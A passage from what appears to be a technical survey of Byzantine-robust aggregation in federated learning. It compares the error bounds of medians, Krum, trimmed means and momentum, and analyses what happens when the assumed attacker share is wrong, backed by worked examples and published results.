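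Most of the weight in the kept set must be honest. If attackers hold exactly λ, the kept set and the honest set have the same total weight and differ in at most λ of it. Any attacker in the kept set is at least as close to the anchor as the honest updates it displaced. The error therefore comes from replacing a small amount of honest weight with attacker updates a limited distance away. This puts an extra factor of α in the constant, but it also makes the rule depend on λ, which the server must set in advance.

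Dahan and Levy's summary table gives the new constant as α · ((1 − α)/(1 − 2α))². Their lemma proves 60α(1 + c), where c is the anchor's constant, so the table shows how the constant grows and leaves out the numerical factors. The difference is large:

| Attacker weight α | Weighted medians | With trimming, numerical factors omitted | With trimming, as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 13.6 |
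| 0.3 | 3.06 | 0.92 | 73.1 |
| 0.45 | 30.3 | 13.6 | 844 |

As stated, the lemma gives a better guarantee than the median only if attackers hold less than about 0.8% of the weight. The factor of 60 comes from a loose proof. For nodes with equal weights, *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound on the same operation with 4α/(1 − α) in place of 60α. With Dahan and Levy's constant for the anchor, this gives a constant of 1.01 at α = 0.1, 7.0 at 0.3 and 102 at 0.45. Trimming then has a better guarantee than the median up to an attacker weight of about one eighth. It may well help beyond that, as it did in several of Dahan and Levy's simulations, but these bounds can't prove it.

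### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The honest spread multiplies κ in every guarantee, so a server can also reduce the error by narrowing the spread before it aggregates. Allouah and colleagues do this in *Fixing by Mixing* with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, where f is the number of attackers the rule must tolerate. It then applies an ordinary rule, such as the median or Krum, to the n averages.

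In the example with 101 nodes, each average covers 100 updates. A node at +1 averages the 51 updates at +1 and 49 of those at −1, so its new value is 0.02. A node at −1 averages 50 of each, so its new value is 0. The median of the new values is 0.02. The standard deviation of the honest values has fallen from 1 to 0.01, and the median of values this close together can't be far from their mean.

Mixing works because any two nodes share most of their neighbours. Each average contains at least n − 2f honest updates, and an attacker can enter it only by being close enough to displace an honest update. Some attackers will manage this and pull the averages slightly off the true honest average. Allouah and colleagues prove that this drift is small enough. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

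8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

As long as f stays clearly below n/2, κ is bounded for all the standard rules, so the new coefficient falls in proportion to f/n, which matches the floor up to a constant. However, the factor of 8 loosens the bound. With Dahan and Levy's constant for the median, mixing has the better bound only when attacker weight is below about 0.06. At α = 0.1, the formula gives 2.0, compared with 1.27 for the median alone.

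Mixing is useful under heterogeneity because it brings the cook's and the solicitor's updates closer together within a single round. Averaging over rounds would not do this, because their data will differ just as much tomorrow. But mixing cannot distinguish an unusual honest node from an attacker. For the ten phones of the previous section, mixing with f = 3 leaves the seven zeros at 0 and turns the three ones into 3/7. The median is still 0, so the error is still 0.43 if the solicitors are real.

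An earlier method, bucketing, also averages updates before aggregation, but it groups them at random. This narrows the honest spread on average, but an unlucky draw can increase attacker weight. Suppose three of ten nodes are attackers and the server forms five buckets of two. If the attackers land in different buckets, they corrupt three of the five, raising attacker weight from 0.3 to 0.6. Mixing involves no random draw, so its guarantee holds in every round. However, it requires the server to compare every pair of updates, which becomes slow with many nodes. Dahan and Levy's trimming compares each update only with the anchor.

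### How far the rules are from the floor

Shi and colleagues list the coefficients of several rules for nodes with equal weights, next to the lower bound α/(1 − 2α). Most of these coefficients come from *Fixing by Mixing*:

- Krum: 6(1 + α/(1 − 2α))
- Geometric median and coordinate-wise median: 4(1 + α/(1 − 2α))²
- Coordinate-wise trimmed mean: 6α/(1 − 2α) · (1 + α/(1 − 2α))

The next table gives their square roots, so each entry is an error in honest standard deviations. The last column uses Dahan and Levy's constant for the same two medians.

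| Attacker weight α | Floor for any rule | Trimmed mean | Krum | Medians | Medians, proof by Dahan and Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 1.41 | 6.00 | 4.24 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.45 | 2.12 | 12.19 | 5.74 | 11.00 | 5.50 |

Only the trimmed mean has a coefficient that, like the floor, goes to zero as α does. It has the best guarantee at α = 0.1 but the worst at α = 0.45, because trimming 45% at each end leaves only a tenth of the values to average.

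The table is a poor basis for choosing a rule at high attacker weights, because its coefficients depend partly on how each bound was proved. At an attacker weight of 0.4, the table favors Krum, with a coefficient of 4.24 against 6 for the medians, but Dahan and Levy's proof gives the same medians a coefficient of 3.

For the coordinate-wise median it is possible to find the exact worst case. Consider one parameter. At least half of the total weight lies at or above the median, and attackers account for at most α of it. The honest nodes at or above the median therefore hold at least 1/2 − α, which is a share q = (1/2 − α)/(1 − α) of the honest weight. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how far above the mean a share q of any distribution can lie, namely √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. Substituting q gives

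error ≤ honest standard deviation / √(1 − 2α)

The same argument works below the mean. Applying it to each parameter separately and adding the squares gives κ = 1/(1 − 2α) for the whole vector. The earlier example with honest values at 0 and 1 comes arbitrarily close to this limit. The worst error is 1.12 standard deviations at α = 0.1, 1.58 at 0.3, 2.24 at 0.4 and 3.16 at 0.45.

The floor has κ = α/(1 − 2α), so the median's worst error is larger by a factor of √(1/α). At an attacker weight of 0.01 that factor is 10, and a better rule could remove most of the error. At 0.45 the factor is only 1.5. Near one half, even a rule that reached the floor would have a similar worst error, because most of the error comes from the honest spread and the attackers' weight.

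Shi and colleagues give centered clipping a different kind of coefficient, 18√2 · α · √h, where h is the number of honest nodes, so the guarantee weakens as the system grows. With 18 honest nodes and two attackers, the coefficient is 10.8. The formula needs further conditions to hold for every attacker weight below one half, because with 500 honest nodes and 499 attackers it gives 284, which is below the lower bound of 499.

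### What a guarantee is worth at 0.4

At α = 0.4, the medians, Krum and the trimmed mean all have valid guarantees. The median's error can't exceed 2.24 times the honest standard deviation, whatever the attackers do. How much this helps depends on how that standard deviation changes during training.

Dahan and Levy assume that all honest nodes sample from the same data. The spread then consists of gradient noise and the effects of delay, which both fade as the nodes report more often. The spread vanishes even when multiplied by a large constant, so a high attacker weight slows training, but the final model can still be as good as one trained without attackers. The main term of their error bound is proportional to √((1 + cm)/T) for m nodes and T updates. With 17 nodes and c = 9, their constant for the medians at an attacker weight of 0.4, reducing this term to a given size takes 154 times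 as many updates as with c = 0.

Under heterogeneity, honest gradients remain spread out throughout training. For honest nodes that send full gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. At an attacker weight of 0.4, the coordinate-wise median has an exact coefficient of κ = 5, so even after unlimited training the bound allows a gradient of length 4.5G. If the honest gradient starts at length 4G, the untrained model already satisfies the bound, and in that case the guarantee doesn't ensure any progress. A perfect rule, with κ = 2, would only lower the bound to 2.8G.

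The guarantees weaken when honest nodes disagree more as the average gradient grows, an effect measured by the constant B. Ruan and colleagues showed that κ alone guarantees nothing once κB² reaches 1. The median's κ is above 1 for any positive attacker weight, so when B² = 1, κ can't guarantee successful training at an attacker weight of 0.4 or even 0.01. The median's error in each round is still bounded for attacker weights up to one half.

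## What happens when the assumed bound is wrong

Every guarantee so far requires the attackers' weight to stay within α_max, but a server cannot measure that weight, so someone has to guess it before training starts. Even a good guess can go out of date, because the attackers' share can fluctuate over time, as *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out.

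### Which rules need the number

The trimmed mean and Krum need α_max as a setting, and so do nearest-neighbour mixing and Dahan and Levy's trimming step.

Centered clipping takes a radius instead of a bound on the attackers' share. The right radius depends on how spread out the honest updates are, which changes during training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, called a radius that adapts automatically an important open question. A simple adaptive version would clip a fixed share of the updates in each round, shortening the longest ones to the length of the next longest. If that share is smaller than the attackers' share, the next longest update may also come from an attacker and have any length, so this version still needs an assumed bound on the attackers' share.

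The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not take an assumed attacker weight as a setting. Their guarantees still require an attacker weight below one half, and how far attackers can push a median depends on their true weight. The coordinate-wise median can be off by 1.29 honest standard deviations at an attacker weight of 0.2 and by 2.24 at 0.4. If a server's operator assumes 0.2 and the true weight is 0.4, the mistake does not change the median, but the operator underestimates its possible error.

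Adding a step before the median can make the result depend on the assumed attacker share again. In bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues set the size of the random groups to the largest attacker share the rule can tolerate divided by the expected share. With an expected share of 0.1, groups of four leave attackers in at most 0.4 of the groups, which a median can tolerate. If the true share is 0.2, attackers can be in 0.8 of the groups, which is more than a median can tolerate.

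### A trimmed mean with five settings

Suppose ten nodes with equal weights each send a value for one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, a skewed set with a mean of 1. Two attackers both send −100, so the correct α_max is 0.2. The last column of the table replaces the attackers with two honest nodes that send 0 and 2, so the honest mean is still 1.

| α_max | Values dropped at each end | Result with two attackers | Result with ten honest nodes |
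|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −19.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −12.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

At 0.1, one attacker's value remains after trimming. If both attackers had sent −1,000, the result would have been −124.5, and they could push it down without limit by sending lower values. At 0.2, trimming removes both attackers' values but also the honest 2 and 4, and the result is too low by 0.67. Higher settings, up to the median in the last row, discard more of the honest values and raise the error to 1.

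Setting α_max too high does not always hurt. If the attackers send +100, the trimmed mean is 1.33 at the correct setting and exactly 1.00 when α_max is 0.3. But the worst case gets worse as α_max rises, and attackers who know the honest values can cause it by choosing which direction to push.

### The price of each mistake

In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyse the effects of underestimating and overestimating the number of attackers, for rules with a finite robustness coefficient κ. They write f for the true number of attackers among n nodes and f̂ for the number the rule is set to tolerate.

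When f̂ is too low, the error can be unlimited. Their example is again the trimmed mean. If all honest nodes send 0 and the f attackers send 1, the result is

(f − f̂) / (n − 2f̂)

Suppose a trimmed mean drops the two largest and two smallest of ten values, but three of the nodes are attackers. If all three send very large values, one survives the trimming and has a weight of 1/6 in the average. When every honest node sends 1 and the attackers send a million, the result shifts by about 167,000. The honest values have zero variance, so bounding the error by κ times that variance would require zero error, and no finite κ satisfies the bound.

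The same thing can happen over a whole training run. Chen and colleagues give every honest node the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and let the attackers send ever larger values. The loss then grows without limit from any starting point and with any constant step size. Both theorems show that an underestimate can ruin some rules, but it doesn't ruin all of them. The coordinate-wise median is an exception because it has no setting to get wrong.

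When f̂ is at least f, the error has a limit, but the limit rises with f̂. Every rule that tolerates f̂ attackers has

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

or, in terms of weight, α_max/(1 − α − α_max). The proof again uses one set of updates with two explanations. Let f̂ nodes send 1 and all the others 0. If the nodes at 1 are attackers, the honest nodes agree on 0, so a rule with a finite κ has to return exactly 0. If they are honest and the f actual attackers are among the zeros, the honest average is f̂/(n − f), and the rule still returns 0. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives the bound.

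The next table gives the square root of this bound, so its entries are errors in honest standard deviations.

| α_max | No attackers | True α = 0.1 | True α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | can be unlimited |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum has a κ of at most 84 times the lower bound. For training, they construct problems on which the average squared gradient ends up at least f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), unless the model never moves. Their upper bound for training tends to 90κG². Multiplying 84 by 90 gives a gap of a factor of 7,560 between the lower and upper bounds for training. They call the bounds tight, but this refers only to how the error grows with f̂ and gives little information about its size.

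The argument for the lower bound also shows which honest nodes lose influence when attacker weight is overestimated. Suppose solicitors' phones hold 0.3 of the weight and every other phone sends 0 for the parameters that govern legal vocabulary. A rule designed to tolerate attackers with 0.3 of the weight must return 0 for those parameters in every round, so the solicitors' phones never influence them, even if the system has no attackers.

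### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, study the case with no attackers, which is presumably the normal state of many systems. They prove that the worst-case error rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. With f = 0, the bound above becomes

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f̂)

The trimmed mean meets this bound exactly, so without attackers no rule with the same tolerance has a better worst case. The coefficient is 1 for the geometric median. For the coordinate-wise median, it is 0.67 with ten nodes and approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows. The two medians have no setting to adjust, so they always incur close to the maximum loss. Yang and colleagues also prove matching limits on how well gradient descent can do with such rules, so the loss extends beyond a single round.

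Yin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a method with the optimal statistical rate does not sacrifice learning quality to guard against attackers, but they assume that all nodes draw independent examples from one source. Under that assumption, the loss in quality shrinks along with the spread among honest nodes as each node gathers more data. It does not shrink this way when the data differ in distribution from node to node.

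An early experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues showed how much accuracy robust aggregation can lose. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits on 20 honest nodes, using a dataset in which some digits were far more common than others. When all nodes had similar data, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the nodes had different data, plain averaging reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The weaker models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

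Centered clipping, which discards no updates, kept its full accuracy of 98.8% in that experiment. With a fixed radius, it has no finite κ, because attackers can always move its result a little, even when all honest nodes agree. The lower bound of Yang and colleagues therefore does not apply to it.

Chen and colleagues varied f̂ directly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, using 16 nodes and the trimmed mean. In half of the runs, four nodes were attackers that sent random noise. In the table, "different data" means that most nodes had images from only a few classes, and "similar data" means that all nodes had roughly the same mix of classes. The entries are test accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 10.

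| Assumed attackers f̂ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With similar data, setting f̂ one too low led to a loss of about 50 points, while setting it three too high lost about two. With dissimilar data, the same overestimate lost 11 points when there were four attackers, and preparing for seven attackers when there were none lost 22. Chen and colleagues report one figure per setting, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

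The drop at f̂ = 3 is striking because the attack was so crude. The four attackers did not coordinate, and their noise was large compared with typical honest values. Dropping three values at each end removes all of the noise unless the four attackers' values fall on the same side of the honest ones, which happens for about one parameter in eight. Noise in that fraction of the parameters was enough to ruin the model, and attackers that worked together could get bad values into every parameter.

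### A bound on the population does not hold in every round

Many guarantees hold only if the attackers' share stays below a limit in every round. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, let the set of faulty machines change between iterations but require that fewer than half be faulty in each. A server that picks a few nodes at random from a large population can't ensure this.

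Suppose attackers are 20% of a very large population with equal weights, and the server samples ten nodes per round. The number of attackers in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so five or more of the ten are attackers in about 3.3% of rounds. The probability that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.0328)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

In such a round, even the median has no guarantee. A trimmed mean set to tolerate two attackers in ten loses its guarantee much more often. That bound exactly matches the attackers' share of the population, but the sample contains three or more attackers in 32% of rounds.

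Larger samples help quickly:

| Nodes sampled | Rounds in which attackers are half or more | At least once in 100 rounds | At least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96% | almost certain |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.023% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn this into a rule for choosing the sample size. Let α be the attackers' share of the population, T the number of rounds and p the required probability that every round stays within the rule's tolerance. A suitable setting below one half exists if the server samples at least

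ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2

nodes, with the fraction rounded up, where D = ½ ln(1/(2α)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − α))). D measures how far the attackers' share is from one half, and it shrinks to zero as α approaches one half.

With 20% attackers, 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 57 nodes. This is more than necessary, since the exact binomial calculation for a large population gives only about 40. The number of rounds, T, appears inside a logarithm, so running a hundred times as many rounds adds only 21 nodes. Allouah and colleagues prove that the formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In their experiment with 30 attackers among 150 nodes, training over 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 nodes.

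Sampling also forces the server to overestimate the attacker weight, because it must guard against the few rounds that happen to draw many attackers. With 15 attackers among 150 nodes and 500 rounds, Allouah and colleagues sample 26 nodes and set the rule for 11 attackers. This makes α_max 0.42, although attackers are only 0.1 of the population. In a typical round, where the attacker weight is about 0.1, the higher α_max raises Chen, Zhang and Huang's lower bound on the error from 0.35 to 0.94 honest standard deviations.

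A larger sample narrows the gap, because its attacker share varies less. Allouah and colleagues derive a second sample-size threshold, above which the required α_max is at most a constant multiple of the population share. With 20% attackers and 500 rounds, this threshold is 186 nodes. Sampling more nodes than that does not reduce the order of the error that remains after long training.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), many methods may diverge if attackers can form a majority of a round's participants, and the probability of divergence grows with every round. Allouah and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Malinovsky and others that clips updates to limit the effect of such a majority. The analysis requires occasional rounds in which all nodes take part. If these occur with probability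 q, the bound on the final error is of the order ζ²/q, where ζ measures heterogeneity as before. With one full round in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times larger than with full participation in every round.

### Choosing α_max by the cost of an attack

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that operators choose the bound by asking "how expensive do we want to make an attack?" Operators then decide how many attackers an adversary would have to pay for, instead of guessing how many exist. The researchers also ask anyone who claims that a system is robust to state the bound it uses.

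Suppose a system has 10,000 honest phones with equal weights and an adversary can add fake ones. Reaching an attacker weight of 0.1 takes 1,111 fake phones, 0.3 takes 4,286 and 0.45 takes 8,182. If the operator knows roughly what a fake phone costs, it can compare the price of an attack with the accuracy lost at each setting. The calculation fails if weights depend on declared data, because one phone can then claim the weight of many. It also fails if the server samples few phones per round, because an adversary with far fewer phones will eventually get a favourable draw.

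Even when the calculation holds, it gives only the cost of doing unlimited damage. An adversary whose weight stays below α_max can spend less and still do some harm.

Karimireddy and colleagues expect a bound of 0.05 to 0.1 to have almost no effect on convergence when attackers are few. Later CIFAR-10 runs by Chen, Zhang and Huang support this only for nodes with similar data. When nobody attacked, assuming one attacker in 16 (a bound of 0.06) lowered accuracy by 0.8 points if nodes had similar data and by 3.3 points if their data differed. Assuming two attackers lowered it by 12.6 points when the data differed.

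A generous bound on attacker weight protects against attack with little loss of accuracy when honest nodes have similar data. When their data differ, the bound lowers accuracy even if no attack occurs, so an operator has to weigh that loss against the risk of an attack. The operator can estimate the loss in advance by training on simulated honest nodes with several values of α_max, provided the simulated data differ between nodes as much as the real data do.

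## Analyses of repeated rounds: how small undetected shifts bias training

Even when α_max is correct, attackers below it can shift the result slightly in every round. A single shift does hardly any damage, but attackers can push in the same direction throughout the many rounds of training.

### How far a minority moves the median

Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and attackers of weight α all report values on the high side. The median has half of the total weight below it. All of that weight is honest, so a share 1/(2(1 − α)) of the honest values must lie below the median. The attackers therefore move it by

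σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α)))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations.

| Attacker weight α | Shift if honest values are normal | Honest values above the shifted median | Largest shift for any honest distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 44% | 1.12σ |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 38% | 1.29σ |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ | 29% | 1.58σ |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 17% | 2.24σ |

Normal noise is mild compared with the worst case, but it makes attackers hard to detect. At an attacker weight of 0.2, any value above 0.32σ produces the full shift, so reporting 0.4σ works as well as reporting a far larger value. More than a third of the honest nodes also report values above 0.32σ, so no attacker's value has to look abnormal.

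Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) based an attack on this kind of reasoning in *A Little Is Enough*. Researchers designing earlier attacks and defences had assumed that attackers must make large changes to do harm. Baruch and colleagues calculated how many honest nodes must lie further out than the attackers for the two groups together to form a majority, then used the normal distribution to find how far out the attackers can go. Karimireddy and colleagues later used this method to calculate a distance of 0.25σ for five attackers among 25 nodes, close to the 0.32σ that the formula above gives for large systems.

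If all nodes draw on the same data, attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation well from their own data, without seeing any honest updates. In the 2019 tests, attackers making up 20% of the nodes lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 50%.

### When the shift exceeds the gradient

The effect of a shift of 0.32σ depends on the size of the true gradient. Early in training, the gradient of a parameter might be 3σ. Attackers pushing against it reduce the median to 2.68σ, which slows training by about a tenth. Once the gradient has fallen to 0.32σ, the same push cancels it. When the gradient is 0.1σ, the median is −0.22σ, and the model moves away from the minimum.

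Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between the aggregated update and the true gradient is not enough for the loss to fall, because the update must also point in roughly the right direction. In their example, three honest nodes send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is close to the honest mean but has the wrong sign. Such reversals become easier as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains.

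Xie and colleagues also state as a theorem that, when honest nodes outnumber attackers by one, attackers can reverse the median's expected direction whenever every entry of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest nodes. With 13 honest nodes and 12 attackers, this threshold is 0.29σ. The claim holds easily for normal noise, because the attackers can move the expected median by about 1.67σ, but it fails for some skewed noise. If each honest node reports 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.029. But the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so it can never be negative.

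The size of the error still determines when progress is certain. An inequality that Karimireddy and colleagues used in their 2021 convergence proof implies that, with a small enough step, the loss falls in any round in which the error of the update is shorter than the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) derives a similar condition for Muon, an optimiser that limits the length of each step. There, the gradient must exceed twice the error, plus a term that shrinks with the step size. (The two papers measure length differently, so the conditions don't show that one optimiser is more robust.)

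If attackers keep shifting the aggregated gradient in one direction, training settles where the true gradient cancels the shift. For the loss (μ/2)x², whose gradient is μx, a constant shift s leaves the model at a distance of s/μ from the minimum, with an excess loss of s²/(2μ). With s = 0.32σ and μ = 1, the distance is 0.32σ and the excess loss is about 0.05σ². With μ = 0.01, the distance is 32σ and the excess loss is about 5σ². Where the loss is almost flat, a small shift can move the model a long way before the true gradient is large enough to stop it.

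Ordinary gradient noise does much less harm because it changes direction from round to round. Suppose 80 of 100 nodes are honest. The average of their updates has a random error of about 0.11σ. Over 100 rounds with step size γ, these errors partly cancel and move the model by about 1.1γσ. A constant shift of 0.32σ moves it 32γσ over the same period if the gradient is too weak to counteract the shift.

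### More parameters leave more room for attackers

Rules that compare whole updates by distance can also miss a small shift made in every parameter. If honest noise is independent between parameters and has standard deviation σ in each, an honest update to a model with d parameters typically lies σ√d from the honest average. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000σ. An update that differs from the average by 0.32σ in every parameter lies only 320σ away, closer than practically any honest update.

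Attackers can also concentrate the error in a single parameter. An update that is off by 500σ in one parameter and matches the honest average in all the others is still only half as far from that average as a typical honest update. Baruch and colleagues credit El Mhamdi and others (2018) with pointing out this weakness in Krum. A coordinate-wise median does not share it, because it treats each parameter separately.

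Krum chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Two honest updates are about 2σ²d apart in squared distance. An attacker that shifts every parameter by 0.32σ is only about 1.1σ²d from each honest update. With 25 nodes, five of them attackers that send the same update, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 18 nearest neighbours. The total is about 15σ²d for an attacker and 32σ²d for an honest node. In high dimension these sums vary little from round to round, so Krum almost always picks an attacker. Under these assumptions, the attackers could shift every parameter by up to about 1.25σ and still be chosen, roughly four times the shift they can achieve against the coordinate-wise median.

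The update that Krum picks in this example is closer to the true average than an honest update would be. If Krum picked a random honest node each time, its errors would be larger but would largely cancel over many rounds. A distance guarantee for a single round doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the smaller error does more damage to training.

It is less clear how strongly the theoretical limits of other rules depend on the number of parameters, d. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues give the coordinate-wise median an error bound proportional to d, but they suspect that this comes from how they measure noise. The exact coefficient derived earlier, 1/(1 − 2α), supports this suspicion because it contains no factor of d. Dimension enters only through the honest variance, which is a sum over all parameters. That sum can still be very large, and *On the Byzantine Fault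 Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists very high dimension as a limitation of the standard approach to Byzantine-robust learning.

### Why the server needs to remember who sent what

Attackers that hide in the noise exploit the fact that most rules treat every round as if the nodes were new. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that such rules cannot reach the exact minimum, even when all honest nodes have the same data. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the senders' names separately in each round. For any such method, there is a problem with curvature μ on which the final loss is too high by at least the order of

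ασ²/μ

however long training lasts. The theorem requires enough nodes for the number of attackers to be at least 4(1 + ln T), where T is the number of rounds.

The proof again constructs two explanations for the same updates, this time using gradient noise instead of differences in data. An example has 1,000 nodes, an attacker weight of 0.12, and μ = σ = 1.

- In the all-honest system, each node reports x − 7.07 with a probability of 2% and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.14, so the minimum is at 0.14.
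- In the attacked system, 880 honest nodes always report x, so the minimum is at 0. The 120 attackers imitate the noise of the all-honest system. In each round, about 20 of them report x − 7.07 and the rest report x.

The number of nodes reporting the rare value varies from round to round, but it practically never exceeds 120, so the attackers can almost always match it. Without the senders' names, the server receives the same data in both systems, so whatever model it produces is at least 0.07 from one of the two minima.

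The nodes' names would distinguish the two systems, because nearly every node in the all-honest system reports the rare value at least once within 300 rounds, while 880 nodes in the attacked system never report it.

Averaging past results on the server does not help, because those results do not depend on which node sent which vector. For the same reason, centered clipping does not help when the nodes send raw gradients, although it uses the previous round's result as its reference point. In experiments with Baruch and colleagues' attack, centered clipping without momentum lost accuracy, as did the other rules.

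For normally distributed noise, the median's excess loss at small attacker weights is about 0.8α²σ²/μ, which falls faster than the theorem's lower bound as α shrinks. The bound is higher because the proof uses rare, large gradients, which barely affect a median even when they come from honest workers.

Memory helps only if the attackers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if an adversary can take over different nodes in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, because one cannot tell from a node's history whether it is currently honest. An adversary that keeps returning under new names has the same advantage. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

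### Momentum

A simple way to use each node's history is to have the nodes keep it themselves. In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, each honest node i sends a moving average of its gradients, its momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

Here gᵢ is the new gradient and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the new gradient has a weight of 0.1, the previous one 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. If the gradients' noise is independent between rounds, the average has a noise variance of

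σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

which gives a standard deviation of 0.23σ. The median's shift falls by the same factor:

| Weight of the new gradient | Noise | Shift at α = 0.1 | Shift at α = 0.2 | Shift at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no momentum) | σ | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.97σ |
| 0.1 | 0.23σ | 0.03σ | 0.07σ | 0.22σ |
| 0.01 | 0.07σ | 0.01σ | 0.02σ | 0.07σ |

Attackers can ignore the instruction to average and send whatever they like. But averaging brings the honest values closer together and does not shrink a constant push, so attackers have to push less to stay hidden. Without averaging, an attacker value of 0.32σ is well within the honest spread. With averaging, it lies 1.4 honest standard deviations from the mean when new gradients have a weight of 0.1, and 4.5 when they have a weight of 0.01.

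Longer averages have a cost, because old gradients describe a model that training has since changed. With a weight of 0.1, the average gradient in the mix is nine rounds old, and with 0.01 it is 99 rounds old. The model must therefore move more slowly when the memory is longer. In the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, the weight of new gradients is proportional to the step size, and both shrink as the planned number of rounds T grows. With identical data on all honest nodes, the average squared gradient then falls in proportion to

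√((σ²/T) · (1/n + α))

The error now goes to zero, which the earlier theorem showed is impossible for rules without memory. Attackers only slow training. With 100 nodes and an attacker weight α of 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without attackers, so reaching the same error takes eleven times as many rounds. Adding nodes barely helps if attackers keep the same share, because α stays at 0.1. If all the new nodes are honest, α falls, and going from 100 nodes to 200 with the same ten attackers halves the term to 0.055.

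The factor of eleven leaves out the constants in the proof. For centered clipping, including the proved constant of 4,000 would raise the factor to about 40,000. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the larger factor reflects the proof more than the method.

### Momentum leaves differences in data in place

Momentum cannot average out lasting differences between nodes, such as the one between the cook's phone and the solicitor's. Suppose that, for one parameter, honest nodes' gradients have noise with standard deviation 1 and lasting differences with standard deviation 0.5, both normally distributed. The attackers hold 0.2 of the weight.

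| Weight of the new gradient | Honest spread | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no momentum) | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

A tenfold increase in memory halves the shift, but the next tenfold increase lowers it by only about a tenth. Averaging cannot reduce the shift below 0.16.

Some software adds up past gradients without the factor 1 − β. With β = 0.99, lasting differences between nodes then grow a hundredfold, while noise grows only about sevenfold. In an appendix to their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues used centered clipping on handwritten digits and enlarged the clipping radius in line with the sum. This worked well at β = 0.9 but failed at β = 0.99 against attackers that trained on false labels, and they attribute the failure to the differences between nodes. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025)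 likewise warns that momentum vectors can drift apart when data differ and break robust aggregation.

### Copying an honest node

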